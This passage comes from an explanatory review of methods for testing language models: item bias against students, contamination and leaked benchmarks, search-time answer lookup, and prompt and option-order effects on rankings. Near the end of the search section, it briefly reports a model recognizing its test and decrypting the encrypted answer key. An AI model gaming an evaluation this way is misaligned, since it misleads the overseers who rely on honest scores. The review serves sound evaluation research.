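The first four items favor the chatbots and the other six favor the students. The experts concluded that the chatbots do well where formal rules apply and avoid distractors based on students' misconceptions. Similarly, GPT-5.2's wrong answers on the relativity inventory seldom matched the students'. The experts thought students do better with pictures, subtle wording and long calculations.

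These explanations are plausible but weak evidence. The experts knew which side each item favored before they explained it, and they did not examine unflagged items for the same features. They also credited the chatbots with handling several steps in item 16 but attributed the chatbots' failure on item 14 to its several steps. Asking for only a list of final answers may have hurt the chatbots on calculations, and a prompt that allowed written reasoning might have changed which items were flagged.

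### How far to trust the flagged items

Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms with a placebo test. For each test, they made 50 datasets in which randomly chosen students took the place of the chatbots, so any flag had to be a mistake. On the entrance exam, logistic regression flagged no items in any of the 50 datasets, while the Mantel-Haenszel method raised scattered false alarms. They therefore chose logistic regression as their main method.

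The difference is less clear on the chemistry test. In the published counts, logistic regression raised more than 30 false alarms and Mantel-Haenszel fewer than 30. Most of those from logistic regression came from items 5, 9 and 10, which had item-rest correlations of 0.11 or less. The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression only for items with a correlation of at least 0.2, a rule that removes item 5 from the table above. Mantel-Haenszel raised false alarms in about 3% of the checks on each test, which is below the 5% that the significance level allows.

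The two methods also point to opposite groups as the favored one on all 20 items that both flagged, ten on each test. If the Mantel-Haenszel results were only noise, the methods would agree on about half of these items, and the chance of disagreeing on all 20 would be about one in a million. A swapped group label in one of the analyses would produce this pattern, although the paper does not mention one.

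The raw scores support the directions of advantage from logistic regression, so those are usable and the ones from Mantel-Haenszel are not. On the chemistry test, Mantel-Haenszel gives the chatbots the advantage on eight items, exactly the eight on which students scored higher. It gives students the advantage on nine items, and the chatbots scored higher on all nine. Zeinfeld and colleagues present some of these reversals as a benefit of controlling for ability. Controlling for ability can reverse a small gap, but the two groups' averages were close, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, so it is hard to see how it could turn the students' 42-point lead on item 22 into an advantage for the chatbots.

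The 120 chatbot responses also come from only six models, and repeated runs of a model are not independent respondents. The significance tests assume independence, so they make the differences look more certain than they are. The placebo test cannot reveal this problem because its substitutes were all different students. A stricter placebo would draw six students and copy each one's answers 20 times. The flagged items show how these six chatbots differ from students, and other chatbots may differ on other items.

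Both methods estimate ability from the test itself, so an item can look unusually easy for models only in relation to the other items. If something unrelated to chemistry made every item easier for models by the same amount, neither method would detect DIF, and the models would appear more able.

### Whether models find the same items hard

If a test works the same way for people and models, items that are hard for people should also be hard for models. Several groups have studied this, mainly because test makers would like models to replace students in trials of new items.

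Buhl (2025), in *The answer may vary*, gave 60 anesthesiology items to five models, 100 times each, and to clinical fellows (doctors in specialist training). For three models, the share of correct answers correlated only weakly with the fellows' (0.28 to 0.29). The two highest-scoring models showed no correlation. In mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between models' error rates and human ratings of difficulty. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* also found low correlations, few of them significant, on the scales of a US national school assessment.

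Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, tested 13 open models as examinees on 667 items from the US medical licensing exam and 528 from the exam for physician assistants. On each exam, the best correlation between a model's right and wrong answers and human difficulty was 0.27. The probability that a model gave to the correct option had a somewhat stronger correlation with human difficulty, at 0.33 and 0.39.

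The researchers also asked six of the models which of two items would be harder for examinees, and combined about 40 comparisons per item into a scale. The best model's scale had a correlation of 0.42 with human difficulty on one exam and 0.44 on the other. Models therefore have some information about what people find hard that does not show up in their own mistakes. This is useful for test makers, but is evidence against interpreting a model's mistakes as if a student had made them.

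A model can imitate students much better when the prompt tells it what to get wrong. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models with 536 middle school students on 15 fraction problems. They first asked each model 536 times to predict a typical examinee's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different sets of answers, while the students produced 267. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning on, the rank correlation between simulated and real item difficulty was 0.24.

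The researchers then gave each simulated student a profile that listed which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, the student had mastered. The correlation for Gemini 3.0 Flash rose to 0.86 with profiles chosen at random. It reached 0.90 when the profiles were as common as among the real students, but the researchers had estimated those frequencies from the same 536 students' answers. The improvement shows that the model can follow a description of partial knowledge, but not that the same fractions are hard for the model itself.

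High reliability also doesn't show that items measure the same thing in people and in models. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, estimated the difficulty of 14 questions about digital skills from the answers of 6,245 Korean adults. They then kept those values fixed and scored 1,300 invented people played by an OpenAI model. Cronbach's alpha for the model's answers was about 0.94, but 12 of the 14 questions had an infit below 0.70, meaning the answers were much more predictable than expected from the human scale. The model chose the lowest answer category in 0.2% to 0.3% of its responses, while people chose it in 14% to 22% of theirs. The questions asked people to rate their own skills, so the result does not carry over directly to knowledge tests, but fixing the human values and checking the fit would work for those too.

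Discrimination, which is how well an item separates strong test takers from weak ones, transfers between people and models even less well than difficulty does. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the discrimination of 793 Cambridge English reading items among students with their discrimination among 42 models, each run with four prompts. Within each exam level, the correlation was 0.23. When they asked models to estimate discrimination directly, the median correlation was 0.01.

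Almost all of the signal came from differences between models. When the researchers used a single model with the four prompts, three of which asked it to act as a weak, medium or strong student, the average correlation was −0.006. Only eight of the 42 models scored in the intended order. An item that separates good readers from poor ones may therefore be of little use for judging which of two models reads better. The result may also depend on whether the models had already seen the Cambridge items, which were public before many of the models existed.

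### Whether items keep their properties in translation

Comparisons with students often also cross languages, as the relativity inventory comparison did. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested how translation affects items by giving the same models every version. They used 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 items from a translated MMLU in seven languages, with just over 100 models for each set.

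The order of the items by difficulty was fairly stable across languages. In the mathematics set, agreement between languages under the two-parameter model was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order in every language). Imprecise estimation alone does not explain the disagreement between languages, because estimates from two halves of the set of language models agreed well within each language.

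The researchers then looked for DIF relative to English, after allowing for some languages being harder for models overall. On average, 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items became significantly easier or harder in translation. Among the items with DIF, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest share of MMLU items with DIF, at 69%, and science items were more stable. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so some of the shifts may reflect small models' weak Swahili more than faulty translations. Either way, an item's difficulty in one language is not a safe guide to its difficulty in another.

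### What a tester can still claim

If invariance fails, the raw scores still describe performance on the particular items tested. The six chatbots answered 76% of the chemistry items correctly and the students 71%. But this five-point gap doesn't measure a difference in knowledge of chemistry, because its size and even its direction depend on the mix of items.

The published percentages show that the mix of items determines which group leads. On the 12 items that logistic regression did not flag, the chatbots lead by 85% to 73%. If the test had contained twice as many items like the six that favor students, the students would lead by about 74% to 71%. Choosing between these mixes means deciding how much diagrams and gas calculations should count. Keeping only the 12 unflagged items would give a fairer common scale, but the test would measure a narrower range of chemistry and lose the particle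 diagrams that chemistry teachers chose to include.

For these reasons, testers should not place a model on the students' scale, for example by saying that it knows as much as a student in the top tenth. Testers can still compare two models without reference to students, provided the items work the same way for both.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) checked that condition on five benchmarks with five families of open models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They kept the half of the items that showed the least DIF between families and weighted them to preserve the original balance of topics and difficulty. They chose the items using one set of models and scored a different set. The overall ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95, but the order of models from different families that had been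 within one percentage point of each other was much less stable. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of these pairs changed places, compared with 19% when they kept a random half of the items with the same balance.

Three other benchmarks showed the same effect, and one showed none. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the changes were not due to a general bias toward one developer. Large gaps between models are thus far more likely than small ones to persist when the items change. When two models from different families are close, the tester should look at the items that only one of them answered correctly and report what those items have in common.

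## Can a test still measure knowledge once models may have seen it?

Two models may also differ on an item because one of them was trained on it. Developers gather much of their training text from the web, where researchers post whole test sets with answer keys on data-hosting sites, and exam-preparation sites, question banks and forums copy the questions. Makers of new benchmarks reuse items from old ones, so an item can also enter the training data under another test's name.

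If every model had seen the same items, all the scores would be too high, but the order of the models might still be right. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, show how uneven exposure can be. They tested four public base models, which have finished pre-training but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and the software let it keep writing after it answered. A base model normally goes on to invent more questions in the same style. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, instead wrote out the next questions of the real test in order, with the options and correct answers. In one programming problem it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

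The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all the options and the correct answer, word for word. The table gives the percentage of leaked items in four of their 20 benchmarks: HumanEval (programming), OpenBookQA (elementary science), GSM8K (grade-school math) and GPQA. The last two columns give each model's average score on all 20 benchmarks, before and after the researchers marked every leaked item wrong.

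| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA | Average score | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 34.6 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when leaked items are marked wrong. But this correction is probably too harsh, because it assumes the model could not have answered those items without having seen them. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 97% of the OpenBookQA items that did not leak. On GSM8K, it correctly answered about 87% of the items that did not leak and 92% of those that did. The corrected average is therefore a lower limit, which puts ERNIE's lead in doubt but does not show that ERNIE knows the least.

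Items that did not leak may still have been in the training data, because this method finds only what a model writes out. It can also raise false alarms. All four models seemed to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande because its sentences come in pairs that differ in one word, and a model that sees one sentence can work out the other.

### Whether obscure inventories are safe

Kortemeyer and colleagues expect that obscurity and separately published answer keys protect many concept inventories. Tufino and colleagues argue that scores on a test that has long been public cannot separate competence in physics from memory. Both can be right, since exposure can be unlikely for most inventories but impossible to rule out for any particular one.

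A benchmark's fame was a poor guide to whether a model had seen it. None of the four base models reproduced a complete item from HellaSwag or PIQA, two well-known tests of common sense, while ERNIE reproduced most of OpenBookQA. Exposure seems to depend on what each developer's data contained, so an obscure inventory could be in one model's data and not in another's. These results may not apply to concept inventories, though, because none of the 20 benchmarks is one, and benchmarks usually circulate as data files with the answer key next to the question.

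Keeping the key separate may not be enough. Qin and colleagues also repeated an experiment with Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without mentioning vocal ranges. When the researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro list the task's instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. It stated such hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for its predecessor. A language model decided what counted as a hidden rule, and a capable model might guess some of them, but the jump between versions suggests exposure to the tests.

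Models may also have seen a test in translation. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes models that researchers deliberately exposed to translated test items. When asked to write out the original answer options, these models showed less sign of having memorized the test than clean models did. The inventories that Kortemeyer's group used exist in up to 35 languages, so a check in English could miss a model that had learned the Polish version.

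Testers can check whether an item is online. *BenchMarker* does this by searching the web and having a language model judge the results. This method matched human judgments much better than searching training collections for the exact text, but its accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% depending on the search service. Finding an item online also does not show that a given developer used it in training.

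### Writing new items

The surest remedy is a test that no model can have seen, such as the relativity inventory before its publication. Tufino and colleagues point out that the inventory covers standard textbook physics, so practice on similar problems may have helped the models. This is not a flaw if the test is meant to measure knowledge of physics, because students learn from similar problems too. The larger drawback is that once the test is published, later models may have seen it.

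Testers can write parallel items that match those of a public test in content and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of solution steps. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers dropped any problem on which the two answers differed. After a quality audit and a final selection to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, 1,205 problems remained, which the researchers named GSM1k.

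Three checks suggested that the new problems were comparable to those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two early models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. A clear drop in a model's score on the new set therefore suggests that the model had seen GSM8K problems, not that the new ones are harder.

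Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the public test. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored almost the same on both. The public test had therefore overstated the ability of some families relative to others. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so exposure to the test did not mean that a model had only memorized answers. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company had removed the test problems from the training data of its largest model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

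A small experiment in *CoEval* (2026) shows that memorizing test items can reverse a ranking. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to memorize 200 public science items and compared it with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o mini. Qwen scored 100% on the memorized items and GPT-4o mini 84.5%, but on 100 new items GPT-4o mini led by 81% to 74%. The new items were somewhat harder. Before the training, Qwen had scored 62.5% on the 200 public items and 53% on the new ones, a gap of about 10 points. After the training, the gap was 26 points, and the researchers attribute the additional 16 points to memorization.

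Language models can now write new items cheaply. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, produced 1,854 multiple-choice items on machine learning and finance from five textbooks for $515. Gemini 3.1 Pro built a chain of reasoning from a chapter and wrote a question that required it, and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the result. Experts found wrong answer keys in three of 100 randomly chosen machine learning items and in none of 102 finance items. But Gemini and Claude were also among the 12 models tested, and a model may find items that it wrote or approved easier than other models do. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a more even arrangement, a symmetric round-robin of six leading models, for a medical test that they can regenerate.

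### Changing the old items

Altering an existing item takes less work than writing a new one. The simplest alteration is to reorder the options, but this only helps if a model has memorized the letter of the answer and not its wording.

Rewording the stem goes further. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) audited MMLU with six older models. A text search found matches for 13.8% of 513 sampled items. The researchers then rewrote 100 items to refer to their subjects indirectly, and the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 7.0 points. The largest drops, 19.8 points each, were in law and ethics, where the search had also found many matches. This pattern is consistent with memorization, but the 100 items covered six subjects, so each of these drops probably reflects only three or four more wrong answers per model. The indirect wording may also be harder to understand.

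Rewording alone seems to change scores little when models have not seen the test items before. *MathConstruct* (2025) presents a set of modified olympiad problems and expects models to have had little exposure to them. Scores stayed nearly the same after GPT-4o reworded the problem statements. The one noticeable drop, 4.0 points for OpenAI's o1-mini, was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing 12 models.

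*None of the Others* (2025) introduced a more drastic change as a general technique, which is to replace the correct option with a statement that none of the other options is correct. In the ADP item, "random movement would bring it there" would become "none of the other answers". A model could then no longer find the answer it remembers, but it should still reject the other three options if it understands diffusion.

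Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to 100 MedQA questions, which come from the US medical licensing exam. After a clinician checked the altered questions, 68 remained for which the new option was correct. All six models did worse on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on familiar answer patterns than on clinical reasoning.

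The drop may have another cause. Rejecting every option is a skill in itself, and people also find such items harder. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports a similar drop, from 63.2% to 28.5%, and a recovery to 57.7% after targeted extra training. If the models had lacked the knowledge, that training would probably not have restored so much of the score. A tester who wants to measure memory should make the same change to new items, because only the extra drop on the old items is evidence of exposure.

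### Asking a model to complete an item

A tester can also hide part of an item and ask the model to fill the gap. Islam and colleagues hid a distractor (a wrong option), showed models the stem and the options before it, and asked for its exact text. A model can often work out the correct answer but seldom the exact wording of a wrong one, so success suggests that it has seen the item. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded far more often on three public benchmarks than on newly written items. They also guessed a few of the new distractors, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so the task does not isolate memory completely.

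The result depends heavily on what counts as success. In the MMLU audit, a similar test flagged 72.5% of cases on average, while the text search had found 13.8% of items. DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of the hidden options but none exactly.

Nananukul and Kejriwal instead hid the whole question, showed 12 models only the answer options of the medical items, and asked them to write the question. The same grader as before judged whether the result matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, while the weakest model managed 9.3%. On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options.

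These figures are only a rough guide to memory. A strong model can infer a question from distinctive options without remembering it, and easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Even if the whole 7.4-point advantage came from memory, it would add only about two points to the total score of a model that reconstructs 26.8% of the questions, and 0.7 to the score of one that reconstructs 9.3%. The strongest and weakest models were more than 20 points apart, so exposure cannot explain that gap. But the four leading models were within about 1.5 points of one another, so a difference in exposure could decide their order.

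### Looking up the answer during the test

A model with web search can find a test question online during the test, even if the question was not in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using AI systems that search the web repeatedly before they answer. They looked for search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question without its answer, and pages that contain both.

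The main system tested, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 72% without search and 87% with it on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It opened a page containing both the question and the answer for about a quarter of the questions, and it got about 95% of those right. These pages often listed the options in a different order, which sometimes misled the system for a step or two before it corrected itself.

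Wang and colleagues estimate score inflation of up to 4% on a biology and chemistry subset of Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the system's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 for which no benchmark page appeared in the search results (20.8%). But the system found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which accounts for at most two points of the difference. The rest may come from differences in difficulty between the two groups.

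Systems also differ in how often they find the answers. On 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the question and answer for 60, Step Deep Research for nine, and Valyu Deep Research for none. Valyu seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, and on a test made from PubMed abstracts its rate was 78%. The leaks barely affected Gemini's score, which was 99% with search and 97% without, but the same difference in access could matter a great deal on a harder test. Encrypting the answer key does not always help. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model recognized the test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

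The simplest precaution when testing what a model knows is to turn search off for every model. If the tester also wants to measure search, Wang and colleagues recommend giving all systems the same closed collection of documents and publishing the full search records so that others can look for leaks.

### Keeping items secret or publishing them

Test items stay new to models only while they are secret, but outsiders cannot check secret items for wrong answer keys or ambiguous questions, or see whether they cover the field. Secrecy is also incomplete, because a tester has to send the items to a company's servers to test its models.

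Zhang and colleagues tried to limit both problems. They withheld GSM1k but promised to release all of it once three open models with different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025, whichever came first. They reasoned that by then the test would no longer separate new models. They expected companies not to train on items received through an API, but as a safeguard they also kept back a few finished problems that they had sent to nobody. A model that does much better on the main set than on these problems may have seen the main set.

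In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the builders of the OpenEval archive argue that publishing test items lets developers filter them out of their training data, and that publishing models' responses as well lets outsiders check whether they did. They accept held-out items, access only for verified users, and release after a fixed delay. Filtering depends on developers being willing to do it, and ERNIE's results show that a test can be public for years and still end up in a new model's data. The argument about outside checks is stronger, since Qin and colleagues needed the published items to detect the leak.

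Wang and colleagues would also require users to register and forbid them to share the items. Such rules can slow the spread of a test but cannot undo it once somebody posts a copy.

A long benchmark can combine the approaches by publishing one half for inspection and keeping a matched half secret. If model A scores 80% on the public half and 70% on the secret one, while model B scores 75% and 74%, the tester has reason to trust the secret half, where B leads. A 30-item concept inventory is too short for this, because with 15 items in each half, a model that can answer 75% of such questions would often differ by 16 points between the halves by chance.

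## The same prompt and settings for every model, or each model at its best

Two models that have never seen an item can still score differently on it because of how the tester presents it. The tester chooses the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, how much reasoning to allow and several technical settings. People who compare models have three views on how to make these choices fairly.

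The simplest approach is to give every model the same prompt, items and settings. Any difference in scores beyond chance should then come from the models. Outsiders can check such a comparison easily, and the tester cannot favor one model by working harder on its prompt. But a prompt can suit one model better than another by accident. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues argue in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) that scores from a single fixed prompt can reflect the choice of prompt as much as the models' abilities.

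Others would give each model the conditions in which it does best. A knowledge test should measure what a model knows, and a prompt that stops a model from working through a problem hides some of its knowledge. But nobody knows when they have found a model's best prompt, so its score also depends on how long the tester searched. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows the effect of uneven effort on embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that software can compare. One of them, bge-large, rose from fifth place to third when it had its best prompt and the others kept their defaults.

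The last option is to test every model with the settings users get by default. Tufino and colleagues defend their main comparison partly by arguing that a typical user would get GPT-5.2 without reasoning and the Gemini models with it. Such a comparison is useful to a teacher choosing a chatbot, but it supports claims about products better than claims about knowledge, because a company can change a default without changing what the model knows. The study also did not fully match ordinary use, because the researchers lowered the Gemini models' temperature from its default and used the API, while most students use an app.

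### Option order and labels

In 2024, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported that reordering the answer options substantially changed models' scores, and Sclar and colleagues reported similar effects from small changes in a prompt's format. The models they tested are now several generations old, so newer studies are a better guide to how large these effects are today.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four small models 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject. They rotated the options, so that a four-option question appeared in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The flip rate, the share of questions on which a model did not choose the same content in every order, was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the easier ARC science questions it ranged from 6% to 30%. Some flips may be random, because the companies'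 servers can return different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero.

Most of these changes cancel out in the total score. When the researchers took each model's most frequent answer across the rotations, its MMLU score was only 0.3 to 2.8 points higher than with a single order.

A model is most likely to change its answer with the order of the options when it is unsure. *Maya a1* (2026) tests a decision model, which picks from a fixed list in one step and writes no text. The model was right on 41.6% of the items where its answer changed with the order and on 78.6% of the rest. Order should therefore matter more on a hard test than on an easy one.

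This may explain why reasoning models looked so stable in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test in the original order and in a shuffled one. Shuffling changed whether the answer was right on five questions for GPT-5 and on 64 for QwQ-32B, and no model's score moved by more than 0.8 points. But six of the eight models scored above 93%, so they had few uncertain answers to change. The two weakest models scored about 57% and 63%, and their answers changed between right and wrong on 30% and 25% of the questions, almost equally often in each direction.

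A large model can still strongly favor one answer position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on 400 legal items with the question hidden, placing the key in each of the four positions in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 8%. Its accuracy was 12% with the key first and 65% with the key last, while GPT-5.6 stayed near 50% wherever the key was. Relabeling the options changed the strength of Sonnet's bias but did not remove it. The effect should be smaller on a normal test, where the model can use the question to choose its answer. Even so, a test with too many keys in last place could raise Sonnet's score for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

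Rotating the options puts each one in every position once, which removes any advantage from position, but other order effects remain because each option keeps the same neighbors. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports on questions with 20 options, to most of which a model gives very low probability. A full shuffle changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers, and rearranging only the unlikely options, leaving the rest in place, still changed 15.3%. For Gemma 4 12B the figures were 11.0% and 6.0%. It is therefore useful to add a few random shuffles to the rotations. In *Maya a1*, two random orders exposed 56% of the unstable five-option items, and four exposed 92%.

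*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) defines two ways to score a model across several orders. Average accuracy gives partial credit, so an item answered correctly in three of four orders scores 0.75. Worst-case accuracy counts an item only if the model is right in every order, so the same item scores zero. Average accuracy is the fairer main score for comparing models. Worst-case accuracy is closer to what people mean by knowing something, but it falls as the tester tries more orders, so two models must be tested on the same number of orders for a fair comparison.

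### Wording and format

*Brittlebench* (2026) tested six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with small changes to prompts such as typos, extra spaces and added quotation marks. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Six models form 15 pairs, and a swap between two models with similar scores is enough to alter the ranking, so the result is less serious than the percentage suggests.

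*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, tested each of 15 models with three versions of the prompt. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The rankings under two prompts had an average Kendall correlation of 0.683, which means that about one pair of models in six changed order, if there were no ties. One model moved seven places. Most of the changes were in the middle of the ranking, and the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart under every prompt.

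*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) shows that prompt wording affects even the strongest current models. It ranked 11 models by how well they obeyed an instruction written in several ways. One rewording reversed the order of 24.1% of the model pairs and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth. A knowledge test should show smaller shifts, because obeying an instruction depends on its wording more directly than knowing biology does.

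Ku found much smaller differences between prompts with reasoning models. One prompt asked for the answer, another described an expert law school tutor and a method to follow, and a third asked for only the letter. No model's accuracy on the 1,037 questions differed significantly across the three prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Ku concludes that prompt design neither improves nor harms these models' performance on this test.

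That conclusion holds for how well each model does, but it is not enough to rank them. Ku treated two prompts as equivalent if scores differed by less than two points, and the top five models were within 1.6 points of one another under the plain prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude Opus 4 by 98.6% to 97.9% with that prompt but trailed by 97.8% to 98.0% with the expert prompt.

### Asking for reasoning

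Hanna and Feng's scores show how an instruction to reason can reverse a ranking. The scores are the percentages of MMLU questions that the same four models answered correctly. The "letter only" prompt asked for just the letter, and the "reasoning first" prompt asked for brief reasoning before the letter. "Vote" is the most frequent answer across the rotations.

| Procedure | GPT | Claude | Qwen | Llama |
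|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only, one order | 81.8 | 84.5 | 74.3 | 59.1 |
| Letter only, vote | 82.1 | 85.4 | 75.2 | 61.9 |
| Reasoning first, one order | 89.1 | 86.8 | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| Reasoning first, vote | 88.9 | 90.3 | 78.4 | 70.7 |

Claude leads GPT in three rows and trails in one. Qwen and Llama rank the same in every row because the gaps around them are larger. Part of Claude's change comes from answer extraction, since 35 of its 1,140 replies to the letter-only prompt had no readable answer. Among the readable replies, Claude's accuracy was 87.2% with either prompt, while GPT's rose from 81.9% to 89.4%.

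One possible reason why Claude gained so little is that it was already reasoning when the prompt asked for only a letter. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, show that many models do this. They gave 29 open-weight models mathematics and logic questions in three ways:

- asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer;
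- asking for only the final answer, without working;
- writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopping it after 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

A prompt that asks for only the answer does not test every model under the same conditions. With such a prompt, 43% of replies to the mathematics questions still ran past 16 tokens, and many of these contained working. On the grade-school problems, the share of replies this long ranged from 0% to 100% across models. On the competition problems, the long replies were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the cut-off answers to the same questions.

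The effect is large even for a strong model. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, gave long replies to 79% of the competition problems with its reasoning mode off. Asking it to reason raised its score by 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request and by 16.0 points over the cut-off answers. Across the 29 models, switching from one comparison to the other changed which model gained more from reasoning in about one pair in five.

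Stricter wording helped only partly. The models still wrote long answers to a third of the grade-school problems when told not to show any working under any circumstances.

Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, with five kinds of prompt. These ranged from a plain instruction to prompts built by software that searched for useful instructions and worked examples. Using each model's best prompt instead of the plain instruction raised scores by about six points on average and changed the ranking of the models on five of the seven benchmarks.

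Nearly all of that gain came from asking for reasoning. The average score was 60.5% with the plain instruction, 66.2% with a request to reason, and 66.3% with the most elaborate prompt search. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons without being asked, gained 2.3 points, while the small Qwen3 4B gained 12.6. The plain prompt therefore favored o3-mini. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% under the plain prompt but trailed by 78.4% to 80.6% when each model had its best prompt.

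A model's built-in reasoning setting can matter more than the prompt. In Ku's tests, switching reasoning off lowered GPT-5's score from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%, larger drops than any prompt caused in the strong models. Turning it on raised GPT-5.2's score from 73% to 85–86% on the relativity inventory. These results favor letting every model reason when testing what models know, unless the tester wants to measure what they can recall immediately.

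### Worked examples

Solved questions at the start of a prompt teach the model the format, but they can also suppress its reasoning. Ariel and colleagues showed their models five solved grade-school problems that gave the answers without working. Compared with a plain request for the answer, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. Among the cut-off answers, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The examples helped the models answer, but many models lost more accuracy than they gained because they stopped working through the problem.

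DeepSeek warned that worked examples consistently lowered the performance of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Aali and colleagues found that adding examples gave almost no average benefit once the prompt asked for reasoning. Few current models should need examples for a multiple-choice test, and leaving them out removes something that can favor one model over another.

If the tester does use examples, the position of the correct answer should vary among them. Nowak and colleagues got some models to score far above chance on random words by keeping the correct answer in the same position. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tried a similar cue on medical questions, giving three examples whose correct answer was always B. When B was wrong for the question being tested, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. Models seem to follow such a cue mainly when they don't know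 the answer.

### Text or image

Testers also choose whether to send an item as typed text or as an image. Kortemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-4o did much worse on items that required their picture than on other items, but they sent every item as a screenshot. Tufino and colleagues also sent only screenshots. Neither study therefore measured how sending the same item as text or as an image affects the score.

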